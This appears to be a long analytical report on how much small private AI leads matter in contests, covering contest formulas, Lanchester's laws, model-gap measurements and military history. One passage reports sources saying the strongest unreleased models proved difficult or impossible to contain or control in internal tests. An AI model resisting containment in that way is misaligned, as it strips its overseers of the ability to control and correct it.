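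A shared gain can therefore help the leader, help the follower or leave the odds unchanged. The case for small private leads correctly assumes that rank depends on the gap between rivals and not on their level, but the odds of winning also depend on whether the contest responds to the gap in units or in percent. Adding the same amount to both rivals preserves only the gap in units, and raising both by the same percentage preserves only the gap in percent.

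### Two values for AI

Board games are one of the few settings where m has been measured. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained AI systems to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A system with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two thirds of the time, as the ratio form predicts for m = 1. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted the small-board data differently and got an exponent of about 1.3.

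With an exponent in this range, 10 percent more compute raises the chance of winning a game of Hex to only 52 or 53 percent. A hundredfold advantage, like the large investor's over the company in the example based on Pilz and colleagues' model, raises it to at least 99 percent.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the difference form to AI companies competing for commercial leadership. In this model, a company's chance of winning depends on how many months before its rivals it reaches a very advanced level of AI. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2.5, so it would beat a single competitor 71 percent of the time. Against two equally matched rivals, the same head start raises its chance from one third to 55 percent. A three-month head start over a single competitor gives it only a 56 percent chance.

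These figures illustrate the formula but are weak evidence about real AI companies, because Gan did not observe how much a head start is worth. He assumed that companies in a race would spend half their compute on making AI more capable, then chose the value of a head start that would make this their best decision.

### Lanchester's square law

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the engineer Frederick Lanchester derived a law for battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Suppose A has x units and B has y. Each of A's units destroys enemies at a rate a, and each of B's at a rate b. Then A's losses depend on how many units B has left, and the reverse:

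dx/dt = −by

dy/dt = −ax

Multiplying the first equation by ax and the second by by makes the right-hand sides identical, since both become −abxy. So ax · dx/dt always equals by · dy/dt. These are half the rates at which ax² and by² change, so the two quantities shrink together, and the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

ax² − by² = constant

If the constant is positive, A still has units when B has none. A's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

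Suppose both sides have 1,000 units, and A's are 10 percent more effective, so a = 1.1 and b = 1. The constant is 1.1 × 1,000² − 1,000² = 100,000. When B has no units left, 1.1x² = 100,000, so A has about 300 survivors. B could have offset A's advantage by starting with √1.1 × 1,000 ≈ 1,049 units, about 5 percent more than A.

A would win even if its units were only 1 percent better, but it would lose most of its army, with about 100 units surviving. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's law is the limiting case in which the larger force, adjusted for effectiveness, is certain to win.

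Lanchester gave the example of a machine gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. It takes 250 of these gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, because the riflemen can concentrate their fire on a few valuable targets. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that large numbers of drones may matter more than slightly better drones.

The advantage of numbers disappears if soldiers fight one on one, or fire into an area without choosing targets. Then ax − by stays constant, so A's 10 percent edge leaves it with about 90 survivors, and B needs 10 percent more units to cancel that edge. Real battles may follow neither rule. Horwood, MacKay and Price, for example, found that air combat does not obey the square law.

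### Repetition and noise

Lanchester's equations leave out luck because they average over many shots. Luck also partly averages out in any contest made up of many small rounds. Suppose one side has a 51 percent chance of winning each round, the rounds are independent, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest.

| Rounds | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
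| 10,001 | 98% |

The favorite's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A favorite with half the edge therefore needs about four times as many rounds to have the same odds of winning.

Repetition can make a contest very decisive even if each round is close to a raffle. A side that is 10 percent stronger wins 52 percent of rounds at m = 1, but it has a 93 percent chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds. A single contest would need an m of about 28 to give that side the same chance. A slight advantage may therefore be worth much more to a trading firm that makes thousands of bets a day than to a government that fights one war in a generation.

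The rounds have to be independent, however. If one hidden flaw in a trading program can spoil all of its bets on the same day, those bets are closer to a single round. The number of rounds a side needs to win also matters. A hacker who succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once in 300 tries. A tool that makes each attempt 10 percent more likely to succeed raises that chance to only 96 percent, because making 300 tries already made success very likely.

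Most elections have just one round, and a small advantage raises the odds of winning less when the result is more uncertain. Suppose a candidate expects 51 percent of the vote against one opponent, and the actual share is normally distributed around that figure. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the candidate wins about 63 percent of the time. If it is 1 point, the same expected share is one standard deviation above 50 percent, and the candidate wins 84 percent of the time.

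The value of an extra point also depends on how close the race is. With a standard deviation of 3 points, moving from 50 to 51 percent of the expected vote adds 13 percentage points to the chance of winning. Moving from 58 to 59 percent adds about a quarter of a percentage point, because the candidate is already almost certain to win.

Uncertainty can change how states behave as well as who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause. When the states know what it would take to build superintelligence, a lead in capability almost determines which one builds it first. When they are less certain, neither can count on winning, and pausing is rational in a wider range of cases. Even a state that is slightly ahead then has some reason to pause.

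### From a better model to a stronger side

The strengths in these formulas are whatever counts directly in the contest, such as votes or working weapons. A better AI model is an input to them. Jia and colleagues compare contest effort to the output of a factory, which depends on many inputs. An advertising campaign, for instance, needs writers, directors and film crews as well as money.

Decisiveness therefore depends on where one measures the advantage, such as in advertising or in votes. In the election with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 51–49 split gives the same odds as the ratio form with an m of about 13, if the vote shares are the strengths. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, illustrates the ratio form with two parties' advertising and sets m at 1. Both values of m could describe the same election, because it takes a lot of advertising to move a few votes. If 10 percent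 more advertising raised an evenly matched candidate's expected share from 50 to 50.1 percent, the candidate's chance of winning would rise to only 51.3 percent.

If strength grows with AI capability c as c^r, the chance of winning depends on c^(mr), so the decisiveness of capability is m multiplied by r. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, a 10 percent more capable model gives a 56 percent chance of winning, compared with 62 percent if strength grew in proportion to capability (r = 1). If AI affects only a fifth of what makes a campaign strong, a 10 percent improvement in that part makes the whole campaign 2 percent stronger and raises its chance of winning to about 52.5 percent.

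Returns may also diminish at the earlier step, from compute to capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier paper, qualifies this conclusion. Scores with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, must converge if everyone keeps improving toward that ceiling, but measures without one, such as the length of task a model can finish, may not.

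An advantage in AI does not always shrink when it is converted into results. Tucker and colleagues' point about small gains near a ceiling applies here too. On a job with 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes the job 13 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it 37 percent of the time.

Fogelson and colleagues add that when a reward depends only on rank, the leading model can win it every time, even as its lead shrinks toward zero. If luck affects the result, they recommend looking at win rates instead.

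### How rivals respond

So far the weaker side has simply accepted its position, but it could spend more. In the ratio form, one more dollar raises a side's chance of winning by m·p(1 − p) divided by what it already spends. If the prize is worth V to each side, both keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize:

spending = m·p(1 − p)·V

Since p(1 − p) is the same for both sides, they spend equal amounts even if AI makes A's money 10 percent more effective. With m = 1 and a prize of $100 million, each spends about $25 million and A wins 52 percent of the time. B could restore even odds by spending 10 percent more, but this would cost $2.5 million and raise its expected winnings by only $2.4 million. So in this case, A's edge stays the same when both sides can choose how much to spend.

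Other models predict a different response. Rasmusen, in a working paper on innovation races, finds that both sides work hardest when they are level and that the leader works harder than the follower, so a lead would tend to grow. In Hirshleifer's difference form, a side that cares much less about the prize may spend nothing. In his example, s is 0.04, one side values winning at 400 and the other values it at 100. The first side spends 66 and the second spends nothing, which leaves the second with a 7 percent chance of winning.

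Copying shortens a rival's lead. In Gan's model, a company that cut its rival's head start from a year to three months would reduce the rival's chance of beating it from 71 to 56 percent. If all companies published their findings immediately, no one could get ahead and there would be no contest. But a company can only copy or respond to what it knows about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines companies that keep new models internal before releasing them. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly.

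Weaker sides can also combine. Lanchester compared an army of 50,000 with two armies of 40,000 and 30,000. If the large army fights the other two one after the other, the sides are equal, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join first, they are nearly twice as strong as the large one (70² to 50²) and win with about 49,000 survivors. A small technological edge would do little against such an alliance, although the allies still have to agree in time.

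In a contest between attackers and defenders, the same technology may help one side more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI adds to a cyberattack and to the defense against it. Attackers' AI can both strengthen attacks and make defensive AI less effective. The second effect begins only once the defender has adopted AI, so the first tools on each side may be a poor guide to who benefits later.

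### How contests use up shared gains

When the sides are equal, p(1 − p) is one quarter, and each spends mV/4. Their combined spending is half the value of the prize at m = 1 and all of it at m = 2, where neither expects a net gain. Above m = 2, the formula implies that each side spends more than it can expect to win, so it no longer describes how sensible rivals would behave. A more decisive contest gives each side a reason to spend more, even though equal spending leaves the odds at one half.

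AI does not necessarily reduce this expense. If it halves the cost of a campaign message or a legal brief for both sides, each still spends mV/4 and produces twice as many. Curl and colleagues predict that both sides in lawsuits will produce more in this way. If AI instead makes the prize ten times as valuable, spending also rises tenfold. Abundance would calm rivalry, as Drexler hopes, only if people valued each extra dollar less as they grew richer. In this model every dollar of the prize counts equally, so the contest uses up the same fraction of a larger total.

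Abundance could even start a contest. In the difference form, two equal sides can both make no effort as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/s, because a little effort would improve a side's odds too slowly to be worthwhile. At s = 0.04, that limit is 100. If AI raised the value of the prize to 200, each side would gain by starting to compete.

Not all of the spending is wasted. A company that loses a research race may still have invented something useful, but two armies that offset each other's strength produce little of lasting value.

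Competing harder can also create a danger that everyone shares. Gan models three AI companies in the period after AI can automate the engineering of AI systems but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. The companies respond as follows when the value of a head start changes.

| Value of a head start | Share of compute for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
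|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The baseline risk of 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the last column is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more informative, and it shows that the companies endanger the gains they all want because each hopes to take a larger share.

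### What one would have to measure

To place a real contest on these curves, a researcher needs to know how much a private lead in AI adds to the strength that matters in that contest, and how often sides win with leads of different sizes in that strength. Data from lopsided contests alone are not enough, because a side that is twice as strong wins at least two thirds of the time at any m of 1 or more. The researcher also needs to know how many independent rounds there are, how much luck matters, and how soon rivals can copy the lead or make up for it.

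Strength is hard to observe. Jia and colleagues report that studies of war instead use troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale and intelligence. They also conclude that existing data can hardly distinguish the ratio form from difference forms. This matters little for predicting familiar kinds of contest, but the two kinds of form give different odds when AI doubles everyone's strength.

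The expected result of a contest also affects the effort that goes into it. Basketball teams rest their best players when they are far ahead or hopelessly behind, so when Jia estimated these formulas, he left out games with a gap of 20 points or more after three quarters. Governments and parties also adjust to their chances of winning. If those that expect to lose adopt new technology first, past results may show little connection between technology and victory, even where the technology helped a great deal. The most useful cases are therefore those where one side got a capability first for reasons unrelated to its chances of winning.

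## Whether advantage comes from the best model or the widest use

A country can gain on a rival by having better AI or by using the same AI in more of its factories, offices and army units. People who think wide use matters more can still care about which country gets ahead.

### General-purpose technologies and the rise of great powers

The main historical case for wide use is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He disputes the older idea that countries rise by dominating "leading sectors", new industries that grow very fast. On that view, the inventing country earns monopoly profits until others catch up, so its advantage comes early and from a few industries. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. They change the balance of power later, often decades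 after their invention, because the gains depend on how many industries adopt them. The country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy gains most, even if another country invented it.

Ding compares the two explanations across three industrial revolutions. In the first, he gives more weight to the gradual spread of machinery through many British trades than to the cotton mills that historians often stress. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could install machines, repair them and adapt them to new jobs.

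In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power. American manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts for one product after another. American colleges and technical schools trained many mechanical engineers, although Germany was ahead in much scientific research.

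The third revolution brought computers. In the 1980s, Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and the officials in Mastanduno's cases worried about such advances. But Japan never replaced the United States as the leading economy. According to Ding, this was because American universities trained more software engineers and American firms in many industries made better use of computers.

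The mechanism in all three cases is skill. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to fit it to its own machines and habits, which takes competent engineers more than brilliant inventors. These engineers come from what Ding calls a country's "skill infrastructure", meaning its schools, professional societies and shared standards.

Suppose country A gets a new kind of AI six months before country B. Each year, another 2 percent of A's firms learn to use it well, compared with 3 percent of B's. B catches up 18 months after A gets the AI, when 3 percent of firms in each country use it well. After ten years, the figures are 20 percent for A and 28.5 percent for B. Even if A's better models always gave each user 10 percent more benefit, A would still gain less from AI overall.

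Three cases are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, which would have helped it under either theory. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner titles his contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". The lack of politics is a real limit of Ding's theory. Higher productivity lets a government buy more influence or weapons, but the government still has to choose to do so, and its rivals may act first.

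Ding's theory also faces a difficulty specific to AI, because its bottleneck is a shortage of people who can adapt a technology to local needs. If a sufficiently capable model could do the adapting itself, the country with the best model would need fewer trained engineers, and its lead would speed up its adoption. The theory would then underestimate the value of having the best model.

*National Power After AI*, an earlier paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also warns against treating adoption as a simple race. It criticizes the assumption that AI will make each country's existing forces and businesses, say, 10 percent stronger, so that whoever adopts it soonest and most widely wins. Major innovations also change which assets are valuable. Railroads favored countries rich in the raw materials for steel, and Germany gained from motor vehicles and radios between the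 world wars because it reorganized its army around them. A country could therefore adopt AI widely and still lose ground if it used AI mainly to improve assets that no longer mattered much.

### Two powers with different strengths

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, applies similar reasoning to the present rivalry in his 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race*. He argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology other countries use, and the integration of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. Leading in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others.

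Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American firms would keep their lead in advanced AI services. Chinese firms would sell slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and make more use of AI in physical industry. He thinks American sales of advanced chips to China make this outcome more likely.

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre (2025), lists integrating AI into the economy and into national security organizations as separate races from inventing it. The writer Dan Wang takes a similar position in a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes. He doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power plants, revives its manufacturing and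 gets its companies and workers to use AI.

Some writers who stress adoption do not expect China to be good at it. Ding argued in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) that China was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy. Kahl's forecast of Chinese strength in factories and machines is compatible with Ding's argument only if industry is an exception or China has since improved.

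Having several separate races also doesn't guarantee a balance, because one resource, such as computing power, can help in many of them. Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Much of that power is used to run models for customers rather than train them, so wide use depends on it too. A country short of chips may have to ration its use of AI even if it has trained many engineers.

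### The case for the frontier

Wide use matters least where a few people can do the whole job, as in a cyberattack or a coup. AI research is the most important example, because success produces an even better model.

By one estimate in Späth (2026), *The Great AI Game*, fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build and advance frontier models. If an AI company gives its best model to a few hundred of them, it has reached most of the users who matter for AI development. They already have the skills that Ding's slow adopters lack, and they work for the organization that built the model. Adoption could take weeks, and the time they save could go into building the next model.

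Späth, a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), combines this view with the case for wide use. He thinks there are two contests. For the United States and China, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", and being second is a loss that compounds. Other countries can do most of what they want, including logistics, automation and targeting on the battlefield, with AI that is good enough. They can download an open-weight model and adapt it, so he thinks they should concentrate on using AI well and getting good terms from their suppliers.

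His division makes sense because it follows from who competes with whom. Austria is not trying to dominate the world, so using a model slightly worse than the best American one hardly affects its position. But smaller countries have rivals too. If two hostile neighbors download the same model, the one that better trains its officials and soldiers to use it will be ahead. Ding's theory may apply more directly to such rivalries than to the one between Washington and Beijing.

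Späth gives less support for his claim about the two great powers. An election under first-past-the-post rules ends on a known day with a count of votes, but he does not identify an equivalent endpoint for AI. He describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which leading companies pull ahead and open models catch up within three to six months. If that pattern holds, the disadvantage of being second would compound only if the leader could use a few months' head start to gain a lasting advantage, such as faster research. Späth calls the pattern an observation about the recent past and "not a structural law".

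### Measuring the gap

The research group Epoch AI found that, from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The two figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from a generous definition of catching up. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

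Because releases come at intervals, the lag in months also depends on which models are compared. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old, so the lag was either eight or five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trends fitted to the Chinese and US models.

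The gap in points can widen suddenly. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, although Kimi's lead over GPT-5 had not changed.

If progress speeds up, the gap in capability and the lag in time can diverge for longer. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both gain 14 points a year, so the gap is 7 points. The leader then starts using AI to do its research and gains 21 points a year. The follower gets equally good research tools six months later, by which time the gap has grown to 10.5 points, where it stays. The lag is still six months, because gaining 10.5 points takes six months at the new pace. Whether the follower has lost ground depends on whether the contest rewards reaching a capability first or being more capable at a given time.

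Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using tests that included two sets of problems developers could not have trained on. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than a small, cheap American model on five of seven benchmarks, and cost-efficiency matters more for wide use than distance from the frontier.

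Other reports give the gap as a percentage and make it look much smaller:

- Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, gave a figure of about 3 percent in October.

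A gap of 2.7 percent in April cannot have narrowed to 9 percent in May, so these figures must come from different measures and do not form a trend. A small percentage gap near the top of a scale can also mean a large difference in how often models fail, as in Tucker and colleagues' example.

CAISI's scale is more useful for thinking about contests because it translates into a chance of success. CAISI says that 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A forum discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, reproduces CAISI's scores of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

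| DeepSeek V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance implied by the scores |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The two models are almost equally useful on routine tasks, which make up much of ordinary work. This supports Kahl's point that the difference is already marginal for many practical purposes. But on hard tasks, the better model may succeed six times as often. That gap probably matters to a government looking for a flaw in a well-defended network, though a company choosing customer service software can ignore it.

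However, the scores depend on the choice of tests. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that two of the largest gaps were on CAISI's own private benchmarks. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests and be weaker on unfamiliar problems, or CAISI, an American agency, may have chosen tests that favor American models. Epoch AI cites other evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, which makes the first explanation plausible. The evidence is thin for some abilities that matter in a conflict. For example, CAISI based its preliminary estimate of the cyber capability of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

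It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag for open models in 2026 than the three-month average it had calculated for 2023 to 2025, whereas Späth says the lag has shortened since early 2024. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and American companies try to stop rivals from copying their models. The best model is only one measure of a country's strength. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

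### What the companies keep to themselves

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

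The sources are anonymous and did not say how large the difference was in months or points, but there is also public evidence. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

The public gap is therefore a poor guide to anyone's private lead. For two countries, the lead is closer to

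private lead = public gap + what the leader holds back − what the follower holds back

If Chinese public models are seven months behind American ones, and American companies hold private models five months ahead of what they sell, the American private lead is a year. If Chinese companies also hold private models three months ahead of their public ones, the lead is nine months. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the private models in either country are. The public gap doesn't matter between two rival campaigns in the same country, because both can rent the same American model.

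Holding a model back can also lengthen the lead, because followers catch up partly through distillation and cannot distill a model they cannot query. Späth warns that countries relying on open models would be stranded if distillation stopped working. But the company loses sales by withholding the model, and its country gives up some of the wide use that Ding considers decisive. A government that wanted the largest possible private lead would therefore have to slow the spread of its best technology at home.

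A private capability also gives its owner a lead only if the owner can use it. Mills's sources said the strongest models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. A company might trust such a model to work on a mathematical problem, where others can check the proof, but not to run a cyber operation. The usable lead may therefore be smaller than the lead in ability. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

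The lead would also change if the leader slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other means. Suppose a follower is a year behind and American companies pause for 18 months. A follower that relied only on its own talent and chips could end up six months ahead, while one that advanced only by copying would at best draw level.

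### Lead time and contest time

Whether a lead is long enough depends on the contest. Suppose two rivals get the same capability at different dates and then each need time to put it to work. The period when only the leader has it in effective use is

window = lead + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

By this formula, the frontier view is right about organizations that adopt AI in weeks, and Ding is right about those that take years. If two rivals need the same time to adopt a system, the window equals the lead. But if an army gets a system six months early and takes 18 months to use it properly, a rival that needs only nine months will be ready three months before the army is.

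The value of a temporary lead depends on when the contest takes place. Suppose a company develops a tool for writing and testing persuasive messages and gives it to one political party and one retailer on July 1. Other companies match the tool six months later. Everyone who gets it needs a month to learn it, so the party and the retailer's lead lasts from August 1 to February 1.

The election is in early November. Without the tool, the party would have lost with 49.8 percent of the vote to its opponent's 50.2. The tool moves half a percentage point from the opponent to the party, which wins by 50.3 percent to 49.7. The opponent has an equally good tool by February, but the six-month lead was enough to win the party four years in office.

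The retailer competes with an equally strong rival over ten years. During the six months, the tool raises the retailer's share of sales from 50 to 55 percent, and afterward the two are level again. The retailer's average share over the ten years is 50.25 percent. The same lead hardly matters here unless customers who switched in those months are unlikely to switch back.

The election could easily have gone the other way. If it had been held in March, both parties would have had the tool, and the lead would have been worthless. With elections every four years, a six-month lead that starts at a random time has a one in eight chance of including election day.

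Governments that go to war have more control over the date. An attacker with a six-month lead can easily fit a six-week campaign inside it. But the attacker has to win quickly. If the war lasts four years, the lead covers only an eighth of it, and the outcome depends much more on what each side can produce and learn to use.

The examples so far assume a lead in a single capability that rivals eventually match. If a developer instead stays six months ahead year after year, its lead doesn't end. Every election then takes place during that lead, and a retailer with exclusive use of the developer's latest tools could keep its 55 percent for the whole decade. A long contest no longer protects the follower, and the advantage depends on how much six months of progress adds to a side's strength. That may be very little for routine work and a great deal for a task that the older model usually fails.

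Unlike an election, competition in AI research has no fixed end date. A company with six months of exclusive access to a better model may make its lead permanent by using the model to speed up its research, provided that its rivals do not get equally good research tools first.

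## What war shows about small technological advantages

Armies have often had better weapons than their opponents, so military history offers some evidence of how much a technological lead helps. The Gulf War of 1991 seems to show that it helps a great deal. In less than six weeks, an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost 240 people, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's victory in the Six-Day War of 1967 was also very one-sided, but Israel lost troops at more than ten times that rate.

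### How technology punishes mistakes

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that neither advanced weapons nor poor Iraqi training and morale was enough to explain the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. Most early explanations had credited one or the other. The Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without the thermal sights of the Army's newer M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At an Army training center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lose mock battles against skilled opponents simulating a force with T-72s, the tanks Iraq's best units used. Iraqi weakness was not enough either, because those units fought back, and earlier armies that fought about as badly had inflicted much heavier losses.

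Biddle's explanation is that new technology made mistakes far more damaging. His main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting, where American cavalry attacked an elite Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and could not stop tank rounds. Their lookouts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews took the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters.

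American technology was well suited to exploiting both mistakes. Thermal sights could pick out exposed vehicles through the sandstorm from more than a mile away. Weeks of unopposed bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their tanks. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army recreated the battle on a computer and reran it under different conditions.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
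|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Both | 2 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| As in the battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Both | 40 |

When the Iraqis made both mistakes, thermal sights and air supremacy together cut American losses from 40 vehicles to 2, saving 38. When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles even with all their technology, so the technology cannot have saved many more than 18. American skill mattered too. In a run where the Americans arrived in a straggling column, they lost more than 25 vehicles despite their better equipment and both Iraqi mistakes.

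Biddle concluded that technology widens the gap in real strength between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little when both sides are skilled. So the same technical lead can be overwhelming against one opponent and modest against another. In his later book *Military Power*, Biddle treats how armies use their forces as more important than either technology or numbers, according to the Ashbrook Center's review, *Transformation*.

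He acknowledged that a simulation is not reality, and this one covers a single battle in open desert. Some critics replied that either the Coalition's technology or its skill alone would have been enough to win with so few casualties. The Coalition's technical edge was also very large, so the battle provides little direct evidence about an army whose equipment is 10 percent better.

### Testing Lanchester's law

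Under Lanchester's square law, the slightly better of two equally large armies always wins. Testing the law requires records of each side's strength and losses during a battle. In 1954, the analyst Engel found that the law fitted the Battle of Iwo Jima. Analysts have since used it as the default model for large modern battles, according to a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Stymfal, 2022).

Daily records from two larger battles of the Second World War gave the square law much less support. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law, which describes one-on-one fighting or unaimed fire, fitted the whole campaign. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) looked for the coefficients that made each law fit best. None of the basic laws fitted well, and none did consistently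 better than the others.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports how poorly the formulas fit. In Lucas and Turkes's analysis, R², the share of the variation in losses that a formula explains, was about 0.1 for Kursk and at best about 0.3 for the Ardennes. Another study of Kursk counted only the troops who were fighting each day and found an R² of 0.62 for the linear law but only 0.29 for the square law.

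That study also divided Kursk into phases, such as the German attack on prepared defenses and the later withdrawal. All the laws then reached an R² of about 0.8, but so did a model that ignored the size of the armies and assumed average losses for each phase. The phase of the battle predicted losses as well as any formula based on troop numbers.

In their own analysis, Pincombe and colleagues found that the more the Soviets outnumbered the Germans at Kursk, the higher Soviet losses were relative to German ones. The square law implies the opposite, that a side's share of the losses falls as its advantage in numbers grows. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavy losses, which would make numbers look useless or even harmful in the data. For most of the battle, the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was also unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting.

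These tests measure losses rather than who won, and the detailed records cover only a few battles. They give little reason to believe that an army with slightly better units will reliably win a large battle, though a larger or better-equipped army may still win more often.

### First movers and fast followers

An army can lose a technical lead if its rivals copy the technology or use it better. Michael Horowitz (2018) considers both possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. According to his theory of "adoption capacity", a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires an army to reorganize, and quickly if it is cheap and companies have commercial reasons to develop it.

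The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw carriers mainly as bases for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies used them as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. In 1940, Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany had hardly any lead in technology, but it won the Battle of France because it had worked out how to use these technologies together much better than its opponents had.

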